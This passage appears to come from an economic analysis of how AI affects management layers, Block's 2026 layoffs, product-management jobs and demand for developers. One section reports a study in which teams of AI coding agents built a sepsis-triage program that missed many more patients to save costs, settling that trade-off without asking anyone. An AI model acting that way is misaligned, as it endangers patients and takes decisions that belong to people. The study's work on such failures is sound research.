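The roadmap idea seems the weakest part. The system can find gaps only where it is already trying to help an existing customer, so it would be unlikely to suggest a product for people who have never used the company. A count of failures also doesn't show whether the feature is legal, profitable or worth delaying something else for. Ng makes a useful distinction in *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*. A system that chooses advertisements for a huge number of pages can't wait for a person to review each choice. When a team makes only a few important decisions, such as which main features to build first, he prefers a person who has used the data to form a good picture of the customer. Most roadmaps involve this second kind of decision, while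 the restaurant loan is closer to choosing advertisements.

### What AI did to email and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of the idea that AI can reduce the work of staying informed. The experiment covered 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. Unlike GitHub Copilot, this tool summarises and drafts emails, summarises video meetings and answers questions about documents. Microsoft software recorded how long people spent on each activity.

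Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to the tool reduced that by 1.3 hours. People who used it in at least half of the weeks cut their email time by 3.6 hours, or 31%. They answered about as many email conversations as before.

Time in meetings did not change significantly, although people used the tool in meetings more than anywhere else. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that a tool that transcribes and summarises can make meetings more useful, and that people may respond by moving more work, such as brainstorming, into them. Dillon and colleagues found more support for a simpler explanation, that people can change how they read their email without asking anyone but can't shorten a meeting unless the others agree.

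The median participant had only one close colleague with access to the tool, and even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, an average of 37% of co-workers had it. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a whole company changes how it works, as Dorsey and Botha propose. It does give a reason to doubt that AI tools alone will remove many meetings. Saving someone an hour of email also doesn't remove a job, so to cut coordination roles, a company has to combine the hours saved by many people and reassign the work.

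### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) gives a different reason why companies have layers. Teaching everyone to solve every problem would be wasteful, so production workers learn to solve the common or easy ones and pass the rare or hard ones to specialists above them. This reduces training but takes time, because the worker has to explain the problem and the specialist has to answer. The best number of layers depends on how much it costs the company to train workers and to have them ask specialists for help.

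AI can lower both costs, but lowering each one affects the number of layers differently. Suppose developers at the invoicing company sometimes run into unusual database faults that they can't fix, and each fix is worth $200 to the company. A specialist would cost $1,000 a day. If each question takes two hours to explain and answer, the specialist can handle four a day. Those four fixes are worth $800, less than the specialist's daily cost, so the company doesn't create the post.

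Now AI prepares a summary of each fault, which cuts the specialist's time per question to one hour. The specialist can answer eight questions a day, worth $1,600 in total, so the post pays for itself if enough questions come in. In this case, easier communication has added a layer. If a coding assistant instead tells developers how to fix the fault themselves, they no longer need the specialist, so easier access to knowledge removes that layer.

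In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) also found that making knowledge easier to acquire and making communication easier have opposite effects on how firms organise themselves. A company with more layers of management can still have fewer managers, because someone who answers questions in half the time can serve twice as many people.

In the Procter & Gamble and GitHub results, AI seems mostly to have made knowledge easier to get, because people with AI managed more without a colleague's expertise. The savings on email look more like easier communication. Dorsey and Botha's model of the company is also mainly a way of making communication easier, so on Garicano's theory it need not flatten the company. The disagreement is about what managers do. If they mostly relay news, a system that relays it can replace them. But if they mostly solve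 problems that their staff can't, easier communication makes each manager more useful, and they become unnecessary only when their staff can easily get the knowledge they need. An engineering manager does both, and may pass on the month's priorities while also being the only person who knows how to get a risky release approved.

### The rest of a manager's job

Managers also settle conflicts, answer for results and develop people. Suppose the invoice team and the tax team both want the same database expert in March. An AI system can show both requests, the dates and the likely cost of each delay, but someone with authority still has to tell one team to wait, and that team has to accept the decision. If a tax calculation goes wrong, customers will want to know who was responsible, and being told that the system approved it is unlikely to satisfy them. A junior developer who keeps making the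 same mistake needs someone who notices and has time to teach them.

Dorsey and Botha accept much of this. They leave ethical decisions, new situations and very serious risks to people, have the directly responsible individuals set priorities, and make player-coaches responsible for staff development. But they argue that these tasks don't need a separate layer of people who do nothing else.

The number of managers a company could remove depends on how much of their time they spend relaying information. Suppose a manager with ten reports spends 15 of 40 hours a week on it. The other 25 hours, or 2.5 per person, go to conflicts, decisions and staff. If AI takes over all the relaying, the manager has time for 16 people, and the company can cut the number of managers by 37.5%, the same as the share of time saved. If relaying took only five hours, the cut would be 12.5%. Dorsey and Botha don't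 give a figure for this share. Their claim that companies can do without permanent middle managers requires that share to be high, and also requires people who are good at technical work to be good at handling conflicts and teaching, and to have enough time for all three.

### Deciding what to build

Ng's argument about product managers partly contradicts the idea that coordination roles will shrink. In *AI Product Managers Will Be in Demand*, he gives a typical ratio of four to ten engineers per product manager. As coding speeds up and choosing features becomes the bottleneck, he expects a larger share of the workforce to do product work. By April 2026 he was seeing some teams move from eight engineers per product manager towards a one-to-one ratio.

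Product managers can become a larger share of a team without gaining jobs. Suppose a team has six engineers and one product manager, and agents triple what each engineer can build. If the company wants the same number of features as before, it needs two engineers and still one product manager, who is now a third of the team instead of a seventh. If the company keeps all six engineers and builds three times as much, it needs three product managers. If the engineers decide for themselves what to build, which Ng says the fastest teams do, the company may need no product managers.

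So the number of product managers rises only if companies build much more and keep product decisions in a separate job. Ng expects demand for product managers to grow if engineers don't take over the work. His letters support the claims that product decisions will take more of everyone's time but that teams will need fewer people to make and carry them out.

Much of a coordination job could also shrink while the part that involves judgement grows. A product manager who spends mornings collecting progress reports and afternoons interviewing customers could let AI collect the reports and do twice as many interviews. Whether the employer prefers that or asks one person to cover two products depends on how much more software it wants.

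Faster building also moves work to departments outside the software team. Ng describes products that a team can build in a day but the legal department needs a week to review, and features that were ready before the marketing staff had worked out how to explain them. A company that halves its software teams may need more lawyers, or may at least find that legal review limits how fast it can release products.

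### Agents have to coordinate too

If one developer directs many agents, the agents may also need coordinating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's models. In each team, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had designed the task so that no program could meet both.

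With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and five points or less with two older or smaller models. Catching fewer cases also made the programs cheaper, so the teams in effect put savings ahead of safety. Results varied by task. On a second task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

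On the sepsis task, the cause resembled a familiar problem in human organisations, with each coding agent working on its own piece. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than a single agent did, discovered the missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem once they found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap, but the link was much weaker on the news task.

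Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with one agent responsible for safety and authorized to change anyone's code. That agent has a coordination role, much like a human manager responsible for the whole product. Replacing developers with agents therefore seems to move some coordination work rather than remove it.

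However, the manager in these experiments was an agent, so they are weak evidence that companies will need more human managers. A single agent also avoided the problem without a manager, and may often be the better choice for a task it can handle alone. But when two goals conflict, somebody has to decide how many missed cases a saving is worth. The teams of agents decided this without asking anyone, though a hospital would want a person to decide.

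## What has happened at companies that reorganised, and to product management jobs?

Block had already laid off a large part of its staff when Dorsey and Botha published their plan for a company without permanent middle managers. Block is the most useful case to follow because Dorsey named AI as the reason for the layoffs and the company must publish quarterly accounts.

### Block's cut

On 26 February 2026, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, he said that a much smaller team, using the AI tools the company was building, could do more and do it better. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year, and he wanted to act before he had to. Block's business was healthy, with gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services) up 24% over the year. According to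 The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*, Dorsey also chose one big cut over repeated rounds of layoffs.

Block had already been pressing its staff to use AI. Futurism's *Block Heads* quotes an employee who told *Wired* that such orders were "crazy", because people would use a good tool without being told to. Staff also had to send Dorsey weekly emails, which he reportedly had AI summarise. This was a crude version of the system he and Botha later proposed, in which AI passes news from developers to the company's leaders. In the spring, Block reported that 100% of its employees used AI tools at work. Because use was compulsory, that figure is not evidence that the tools helped.

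Dorsey told *Wired* that in December 2025 AI tools, already good at new projects, became able to handle large existing programs too. According to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block AI Layoffs*, he named Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3, though both models came out in early February. By either date, Block had less than three months' experience with the tools that supposedly made 4,000 people unnecessary. Dorsey called the layoffs "proactive", which seems fair, since he was betting on what the tools would soon be able to do.

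### What Block's agents did next

By early April, Block's main coding agent, Builderbot, was making 15% of the changes to the code that customers use, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its first-quarter letter to shareholders. A person stepped in only to approve the release of these changes. In the first half of April, Builderbot and other AI tools also reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes.

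By June, agents "helped write and review nearly all" such changes, according to Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). This can't be compared directly with April's 15%, which covers only changes that an agent made nearly unaided, while the June figure would also include changes that a developer wrote with an agent's help. Neither figure measures how often people had to correct an agent's work or how many of its attempts they threw away.

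Block also reported that code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5-fold between January and mid-April. The job cuts came during that period and may explain part of the rise. If Block lost 40% of its engineers, the same share as of its whole staff, and the total number of changes stayed the same, changes per engineer would have risen about 1.7-fold (1/0.6). A 2.5-fold rise would then mean that the total grew by half (0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5), which would still be impressive after losing so many people. But the average would also have risen if Block mostly kept the engineers who changed the most code.

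Block's quality figures are more encouraging. The rate of incidents (faults that affect the running service) after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter. Block credits both AI and a wider effort to make its systems reliable. The cut came about two thirds of the way through that quarter, so the larger staff did much of the work. Block says the rate kept falling in the two months after the cut, which is some evidence against the fear that losing so many people would quickly cause more faults.

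The total number of incidents may not fall as much as the rate of incidents per change, because the number of changes may rise. For example, if the rate fell by 40% while the number of changes rose by 50%, customers would see 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as many incidents, a fall of 10%.

### What the accounts can show

Block's results have been good since the cut. In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% to $3.23 billion and adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). Adjusted operating income is profit from running the business, excluding items such as restructuring and legal charges.

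The table shows how much gross profit grew from the same quarter a year earlier, for Block as a whole and its two main businesses. Cash App is a payment and banking app for consumers, and Square serves shops and restaurants.

| Quarter | Block | Cash App | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 16% | 11% |
| Q3 2025 | 18% | 24% | 9% |
| Q4 2025 | 24% | 33% | 7% |
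| Q1 2026 (cut in February) | 27% | 38% | 9% |
| Q2 2026 | 25% | 31% | 13% |
| Q3 2026 | 22% | 27% | 14% |

Growth sped up for a year before the cut and has slowed in both full quarters since. Block expects it to slow further, with a forecast of 15% for 2027 (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). The slowdown doesn't prove that the cut did harm, because fast growth is hard to keep up as a business gets bigger. But a reader who sees only the 22% could easily credit the reorganisation with growth that began well before it.

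Much of the growth came from lending. In the second quarter, Block's gross profit rose $629 million from a year earlier. Its Financial Solutions category, where consumer loans drove the growth, accounted for $387 million of that, or 62%. Cash App had only about 3% more monthly users, so it was mostly earning more from existing users. For the third quarter, 24/7 Wall St. attributes the jump in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

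More lending also means more bad loans. Block counts these losses as an operating expense, so they don't reduce gross profit. According to Shaju and Srivastava, losses on loans and other customer payments rose 65.6% in the third quarter to $601.7 million. That increase of about $238 million equals roughly two fifths of the increase in gross profit.

Block uses its own programs to decide whom to lend to, so its lending can still depend on software. But it built its fastest-growing products before the cut, when it had more staff. Cash App Borrow, which offers short-term loans, more than tripled its volume in the last quarter of 2025. Afterpay Post-Purchase, which lets customers pay in instalments for something they have already bought, was also growing quickly by that December. Even Moneybot, the AI assistant that Block made available to all Cash App customers in 2026, was in testing before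 the cut.

Square is better evidence for Dorsey, because its growth doubled from 7% before the cut to 14% and it depends less on lending. But Block attributes the improvement to hiring more field sales staff, signing up outside firms to sell Square and simplifying its prices. A one-off tariff refund also added about two percentage points in the second quarter, although this roughly offset a one-off payment that had raised the previous year's figure.

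### Spending on developers fell less than the headcount

Block spent $636 million on product development in the third quarter, 11% less than a year earlier, according to *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. Savings on developers should appear in this part of the accounts. The spending had fallen 16% in the second quarter. In the first quarter it rose because of the cost of the layoffs, but fell 9% excluding that cost.

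These are small savings for a company that lost 40% of its people. If pay made up 70% of product development spending and the department also shrank by 40%, spending would have fallen by 28%, all else being equal. The actual fall was smaller, probably because the cut spared developers somewhat, the remaining ones cost more, or other spending grew. Block confirms that higher software and cloud costs offset part of the savings on staff in the first quarter.

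An 11% fall in product development spending saved Block almost $80 million in the quarter. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million over the same period, so the lower spending can account for less than a fifth of the improvement. The restructuring cost about $495 million.

Block meanwhile spent 21% more on sales and marketing in the second quarter than a year earlier. Its total adjusted operating expenses rose 16%, partly because of the bad loans. The increase in sales and marketing resembles what Ng described, with work moving to other departments as building gets faster, although Block may simply have seen a good opportunity to win customers.

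### Why the results don't test the reorganisation

To measure the effect of the cut, one would need to know how Block would have done with 10,000 people. A similar company that kept its staff could give a rough idea. Block's growth fell by two points after February, from 24% to 22%. If the other company's growth had fallen by five points over the same period, the cut would seem to have helped Block's growth by three points. If it had not fallen, the cut would seem to have reduced Block's growth by two points. But no company is an obvious match, since few combine a consumer bank, a loan business and a till system for shops. The American economy also grew at its fastest pace in a year in the third quarter, and consumers kept spending, which would have helped Cash App at any staff size.

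The effects of job cuts are also hard to judge early, because a payments company keeps earning from code it wrote years ago and can look more profitable for some time after cutting developers. If the smaller staff misses the chance to build a new product or lets old systems deteriorate, revenue might not suffer until 2027 or 2028.

Dorsey may be sincere, but Block also has a growing financial interest in its reorganisation being seen as a success, because it now sells the method it uses. In July it launched Buzz, a system in which people and agents work together, promising that Buzz would reduce "coordination drag". It has since begun offering other companies a business version called Builderlab, and expects its first revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter.

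### Amazon, Meta and GitLab

Amazon has forecast that AI will reduce its staff, but it has attributed its largest job cuts to other causes. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that the company would probably need fewer people as AI automated tasks (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). That October, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Jassy told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet, and blamed the extra people and layers the company had added as it grew. Another 16,000 cuts followed in January 2026, and Amazon again said it was removing layers and bureaucracy.

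Meta has set up a team with 50 employees per manager. Talking to each of them for half an hour a week would take 25 hours. A manager can't support that many people in the usual way, so the employees must either need little help or get it from someone else. This may work well for experienced engineers who choose their own work, but it would work poorly for new graduates. One such team is weak evidence about what the rest of a company could do.

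GitLab has reorganised into roughly 60 smaller teams and removed layers of management. It is a favourable place to try such a reorganisation because its published working rules already put much of the company's coordination in writing, so AI has more text to work from than at most firms. GitLab also sells AI tools to software developers, so it has the same kind of interest in the result as Block.

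Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs in customer support, where AI had taken over some of the work, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed fewer people. Support staff answer many similar questions, so a company can count how many AI resolves. AI's effect on a software team is harder to measure because the team's tasks differ from month to month.

### Other reasons to cut staff

**Too much hiring during the pandemic.** Many technology companies hired heavily between 2020 and 2022, when demand for online services jumped and borrowing was cheap. According to Angelo, Dorsey acknowledged that Block's layoffs were partly a reaction to overhiring during Covid. Critics go further. Tangermann's *Block Bloat* quotes one who called the cut "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume."

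Both explanations predict much the same results. An overstaffed company can lose many people and carry on as before, whether or not it has good AI, and so can a company where AI does the work. One way to tell the explanations apart would be to look at firms that hired just as heavily but use little AI. If those firms could cut as deeply with as little harm, AI was not what made Block's cut possible.

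Pressure for higher profits could also explain job cuts at a healthy company. On the day of the layoffs, Block forecast adjusted operating income of $3.20 billion for 2026, or 26% of gross profit, up from 20% in 2025. At the 2025 margin, the same gross profit would have produced about $2.45 billion. The difference of $750 million comes to almost $190,000 for each of the 4,000 people leaving, so savings on pay could plausibly account for most of it. Block's share price rose nearly 18% the next day. Dorsey's explanation could still be true, since a company may want higher profits and also believe that AI makes them possible.

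A company that spends a lot on AI may also cut staff to cover the cost, even if AI can't yet do the work of those who leave. Block's rising software and cloud costs are a small example of this pressure. The motive is probably stronger at Amazon and Meta, which spend enormous sums on data centres. AI causes layoffs made for this reason, but they aren't evidence that it has replaced anyone.

### How often is AI the real reason?

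"AI washing" means blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway. It is tempting because saying that the company uses new technology well sounds better to investors than admitting that it hired too many people.

Counting the reasons that companies announce doesn't correct for this. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts in the United States, recorded about 1.2 million in 2025. Employers gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of them, or under 5%. AI washing would make this figure too high, but companies could also hide the role of AI to avoid bad publicity, which would make it too low.

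Confidential surveys of employers should be more reliable. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in its region in August 2025, only about 1% of service companies said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. Angelo also mentions a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that AI had not yet had any major effect on their firms' operations. A January 2026 report by the consultancy Oxford Economics found that many layoffs chief executives had linked to AI were really the result of earlier overhiring.

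All of this evidence covers the time before the release of the tools that Dorsey credits, or the first few weeks after it. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that AI's effects on jobs were still ambiguous in 2025, but that its abilities had since advanced quickly and that competition might push other firms to follow Block. He may well be right, and the surveys can't show otherwise, but they do show that public statements went beyond what most employers had experienced by early 2026.

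### Have product managers lost more jobs than developers?

If AI mainly removes coordination work, product managers should be losing jobs faster than developers. Companies' announcements are little help in checking this. Dorsey's letter gives a total for Block's cut but doesn't break it down by occupation.

Official US statistics don't show what has happened to product management jobs, because the occupational classification has no separate category for product managers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can count software developers and project management specialists, but it may count a product manager as a marketing manager or in another related group. Researchers can instead use job advertisements, which they can sort by title. Advertisements reflect changes in demand quickly, but they measure only the jobs that companies want to fill, and a company can advertise for product managers while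 dismissing others.

When employers merge jobs, it becomes harder to compare the number of advertisements for each job title over time. Suppose that employers in a city advertise 1,000 developer jobs and 150 product manager jobs one year, and 800 and 100 the next. Developer advertisements have fallen by 20% and product manager advertisements by 33%, so product management seems to be shrinking faster. Now suppose that 30 of the 800 developer advertisements are for "product engineers", who decide what to build and also build it. If those 30 are counted as product management instead, developer advertisements have fallen by 23% and product management advertisements by only 13%, so development seems to be shrinking faster.

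Whether to count those 30 vacancies depends on the question. If employers insist on engineering experience, the jobs are no longer open to a product manager who can't write software, even with an agent to help. Someone asking whether companies still need people to make product decisions should include them. Ng has seen both merged jobs and teams with one product manager per engineer. Companies could therefore be moving in both directions at once, which would leave the average ratio of developers to product managers almost unchanged.

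The claim that product management has shrunk faster than engineering remains unproven. To test it, researchers would need to read the duties as well as the title in each job advertisement, and follow the same employers over several years. Surveys by companies that sell tools to product managers are a poor substitute, because those companies' customers are people who still have the job.

### Smaller teams and more engineers

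Gartner, a technology consultancy, forecasts that 60% of organisations will use smaller software teams at scale by 2029, compared with 15% in 2026. It also expects companies to need more software engineers.

The two predictions can both be true if companies add enough teams. A company that goes from ten teams of eight engineers to 25 teams of four would have 100 engineers instead of 80.

The forecast deserves some caution because adoption would have to quadruple in three years, and Gartner sells advice to the companies that would be reorganising. The percentage also counts organisations, so a bank with 5,000 developers weighs as much as a firm with 50. But Gartner's combination usefully corrects how people often read cases like Block's. Block reduced both the size of its teams and its total staff, but only the staff cuts reduce the number of jobs. Whether a company with small teams ends up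 with more or fewer engineers depends on how much more software it can sell or use once each team can build it more cheaply.

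## Why might cheaper software increase the demand for developers?

A company needs more developers if cheaper software attracts enough new orders to add more work than AI saves. When each developer produces more, a feature takes fewer hours, which lowers the demand for developers, but it also costs less, so customers want more features. Raymond and Dillon describe the same two effects inside a single firm, and add that firms also move tasks between jobs, which changes the kind of developer they look for.

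The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity customers buy rises when the price falls by 1%.

### How large the response has to be

Suppose that developers' wages are the only cost of software and that competition keeps the price equal to the cost. If a developer earns *w* a year and builds *A* features a year, a feature costs w/A. With a constant elasticity, customers buy

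Q = k(w/A)^(−e)

features a year, where *k* depends on the size of the market. The number of developers is the number of features divided by the number each developer builds:

L = Q/A = k · w^(−e) · A^(e−1)

If wages stay constant, employment is proportional to A^(e−1), so it rises with output per developer (A) only if *e* is above 1. Suppose output per developer doubles. Employment doubles if *e* is 2, stays the same if *e* is 1 and falls by 29% if *e* is 0.5. The dividing line is 1 because all customer spending goes to developers' wages. When *e* is 1, customers buy just enough extra software to keep their total spending unchanged, and that spending pays for the same number of developers.

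Quantity here means new and improved software. Copying the invoicing program for another customer costs almost nothing and needs no developer.

The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). He expected more efficient engines and furnaces to increase Britain's coal use, although some people hoped they would make the supply last longer. If a furnace burns less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable, new firms enter, the price of iron falls and buyers want more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than before. He wrote that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third, yet the total they burned rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

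Economists call this the Jevons paradox. It holds for coal, as for developers, only if demand is elastic enough. The Scottish figures don't prove that demand was elastic enough, because the new railways would have needed a lot of iron even at the old price. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that when software gets cheaper, people start to build it for purposes that were always possible but not worth the cost. The paper applies the paradox to software only as a way of thinking about the problem, and treats how strongly demand responds as an open empirical question.

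For a single company, *e* depends on how many such purposes it has. Suppose the invoicing company has a list of possible projects that would each cost $100,000, and four of them are worth more than that. If AI cuts the cost to $80,000 each, those four cost $320,000 instead of $400,000. If one more project is worth between $80,000 and $100,000, the company spends $400,000 again and needs as many developers as before. If two more are, it spends $480,000 and needs 20% more developers.

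Demand also tends to be more elastic for one company than for a whole industry. If the invoicing company cuts its price, many of its new customers will come from rival invoicing programs, whose developers will then have less work. Raymond and Dillon warn that this business-stealing could make the effect on the whole market worse than the effect on the firms that adopt AI.

### When coding is only part of the cost

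Coding is only part of the cost of software, just as coal was only part of the cost of making iron. Suppose coding makes up 40% of the cost of a feature and AI halves the cost of coding. A feature that used to cost $100 would then need $20 of coding and $60 of other work, so it would cost $80, or 20% less. The table shows how the amount of work changes for different values of *e*.

| *e* | Features built | Coding work | Other work | Total work |
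|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −44% | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | −38% | +25% | 0% |
| 2 | +56% | −22% | +56% | +25% |
| 4 | +144% | +22% | +144% | +95% |

If *e* is 2, customers buy 0.8^(−2) = 1.56 times as many features. Each needs half as much coding as before, so coding work falls by 22%. Other work rises by 56%, and total work rises by 25%.

Total work still grows whenever *e* is above 1. But if each feature takes half as much coding, the number of features has to double to keep the amount of coding work the same. With a 20% price cut, that requires an *e* of about 3.1, since 0.8^(−3.1) ≈ 2. So the total number of jobs can grow while the number of coding jobs shrinks.

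Better AI widens this gap. If coding becomes five times as fast, a feature costs 32% less. With an *e* of 2, total work rises by 47% and coding work falls by 57%. Coding work would grow only if *e* exceeded about 4.2. If coding took no time, the price would fall by 40% and total work would rise by 67% with an *e* of 2, but no coding work would remain, whatever the elasticity.

Many developers would then have the same job with a different mix of tasks. In the example with an *e* of 2, coding falls from 40% of all the work to 25%. People who do little except write code are in a worse position.

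Developers don't do all of the other work. Suppose 20% of the original work was deciding what to build, as in the 100-hour instalment feature, and that product managers do this while developers do everything else. With an *e* of 2, product managers' work rises by 56% and developers' work by only 17%.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every feature needs the same amount of other work, however little coding costs. But a company could have AI write far more automated tests so that people test less. The best evidence suggests that such substitution has been limited so far. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate how easily AI's output at one step can replace human effort at the next. Their estimate is 0.25, on a scale where zero means that the two are always needed in fixed proportions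 and one means that they replace each other fairly easily. They caution that their model is highly simplified, and they fitted it to data on early tools that only completed code.

Wages may not stay constant either. If companies compete for the same developers to build more software, wages rise and the price of software falls by less. With an *e* of 2, a 10% rise in wages would cut the growth in total work from 25% to about 3%.

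AI also costs money. If agents save $20 of coding on each feature but cost $10 to run, the price falls only to $90. Customers then buy 23% more features, and total human work is 1% lower than before AI. If a company's spending on agents approaches the levels at OpenAI, nearly all the saving could go to the AI provider.

The price might also fall by less than the cost. A company with few rivals can keep the saving as profit, and even in a competitive market the price also has to cover sales, support and servers. Block's product development spending in the third quarter of 2026 equalled about a fifth of its gross profit. If development makes up 30% of what customers pay, cutting its cost by 20% lowers the price by 6%. With an *e* of 2, customers would buy 13% more software, but development work would still fall by 9%. To keep development work from falling, *e* would have to be about 3.6.

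This matters less for the many developers who write software for their employer's own use, for example at a bank or a hospital. The employer pays for the development directly, so it gets the whole saving and can spend it on more projects.

### Two decades of growing output

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) makes the best-known case that demand for software is elastic. Bessen, an economist at Boston University, measures output per developer as the value of software produced in the United States, adjusted for price changes, divided by the number of developers. It grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022, and by 6.0% a year from 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers even though each one produced more.

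Bessen gives only one growth rate for total output, so his data don't directly show whether growth sped up after 2022. His count of developers suggests that it did. The count grew by roughly 5% a year after ChatGPT's release, which, combined with 6.0% more output per developer, implies that output grew by about 11% a year. Three years is a short period, and Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive.

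Changes such as cloud computing, open-source software and automated testing raised output per developer by 150% between 2003 and 2025, and the number of developers kept growing. Bessen therefore finds it hard to see why a further 50% improvement from AI would reduce that number.

But growth in output doesn't measure *e*. Output per developer rose by about 4.2% a year over the whole period. If lower prices caused all the growth in software output, *e* would be 9.3 divided by 4.2, or about 2.2. But customers also bought more software for other reasons, such as the spread of smartphones and online shopping. If these alone would have raised demand by 5% a year at constant prices, lower prices would account for only 4.3 points of the growth, and *e* would be about 1. Bessen's figures are consistent with both values. AI would create jobs by making software cheaper if *e* is 2.2 but not if it is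 1, though the number of developers might grow anyway.

The speed of the change also matters if *e* is below 1. With an *e* of 0.5, a 50% rise in output per developer reduces employment by 18%. Spread over twenty years, that is a loss of about 1% a year, which 5% annual growth in demand would more than offset. If the same improvement came all at once, replacing the lost jobs would take about four years of such growth.

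No published study seems to have estimated *e* for software directly. An estimate would require a fall in price whose cause is unrelated to demand, and software prices are hard to measure because each version differs from the one before.

### What happened to cloth

Even an accurate estimate from past data could mislead, because elasticity can change. Bessen gives the example of textiles, where machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the 19th century. The price fell sharply, people bought much more cloth, and mills hired more workers for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had full wardrobes and manufacturers already used textiles for many things besides clothing. Lower prices then produced few extra sales, so better machines began to reduce employment. Bessen sees the same pattern in steel and cars, where employment rose for a long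 time and then stopped rising.

In the formula, *e* was above 1 while cloth was expensive and fell below 1 once people had enough cloth. This drop did not require any change in the machines. For software, *e* could also fall below 1 if customers lose interest in new or improved products.

Demand for software has some protection from saturation because software isn't a single product. A business that has all the invoicing software it wants may still want programs for stock control or hiring. New laws and new devices also make old programs inadequate, which rarely happens with clothes. But this only suggests that saturation might come late, since textile workers in 1900 could have made a similar argument about the many uses of cloth.

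### How much more software there is

The amount of new code has grown a lot since 2025. GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits (saved sets of changes to code) in the year to 30 September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Projects accepted 1.3 billion pull requests, up from 402 million two years earlier. These figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). September 2026 had 7.38 billion commits, more than five times as many as September 2025, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

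Agents produced much of this growth. They wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September, when they drafted 110 million, about six times as many as in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share may be higher. Based on these figures, pull requests without a detected agent also rose, from around 90 million in March to perhaps 160 million in September.

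Like other counts of activity, these totals don't measure usefulness, and they depend heavily on definitions. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for 2025 at less than half of GitHub's figure for the year to September 2025.

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code becomes published software. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Among developers who adopted every type of tool, up to agents that work alone, lines of code rose about 17-fold and commits rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) rose by only 30%. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may reflect a busy period in their work. With the same method, the researchers found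 that commits rose by 23% among developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI.

Demirer and colleagues found that developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but it rose from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

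Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, reports similar estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, with about 600,000 new apps in Apple's store in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026. Submissions had been rising steadily over several years from a low of around 420,000, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*, so AI agents didn't start this growth.

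People have hardly used the additional apps. Downloads from Apple's store rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026, while the number of new apps doubled (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Demirer and colleagues measured the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months. The total was about the same in 2025 as in 2024 in Apple's and Google's stores, and it fell in Chrome's, as it had before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

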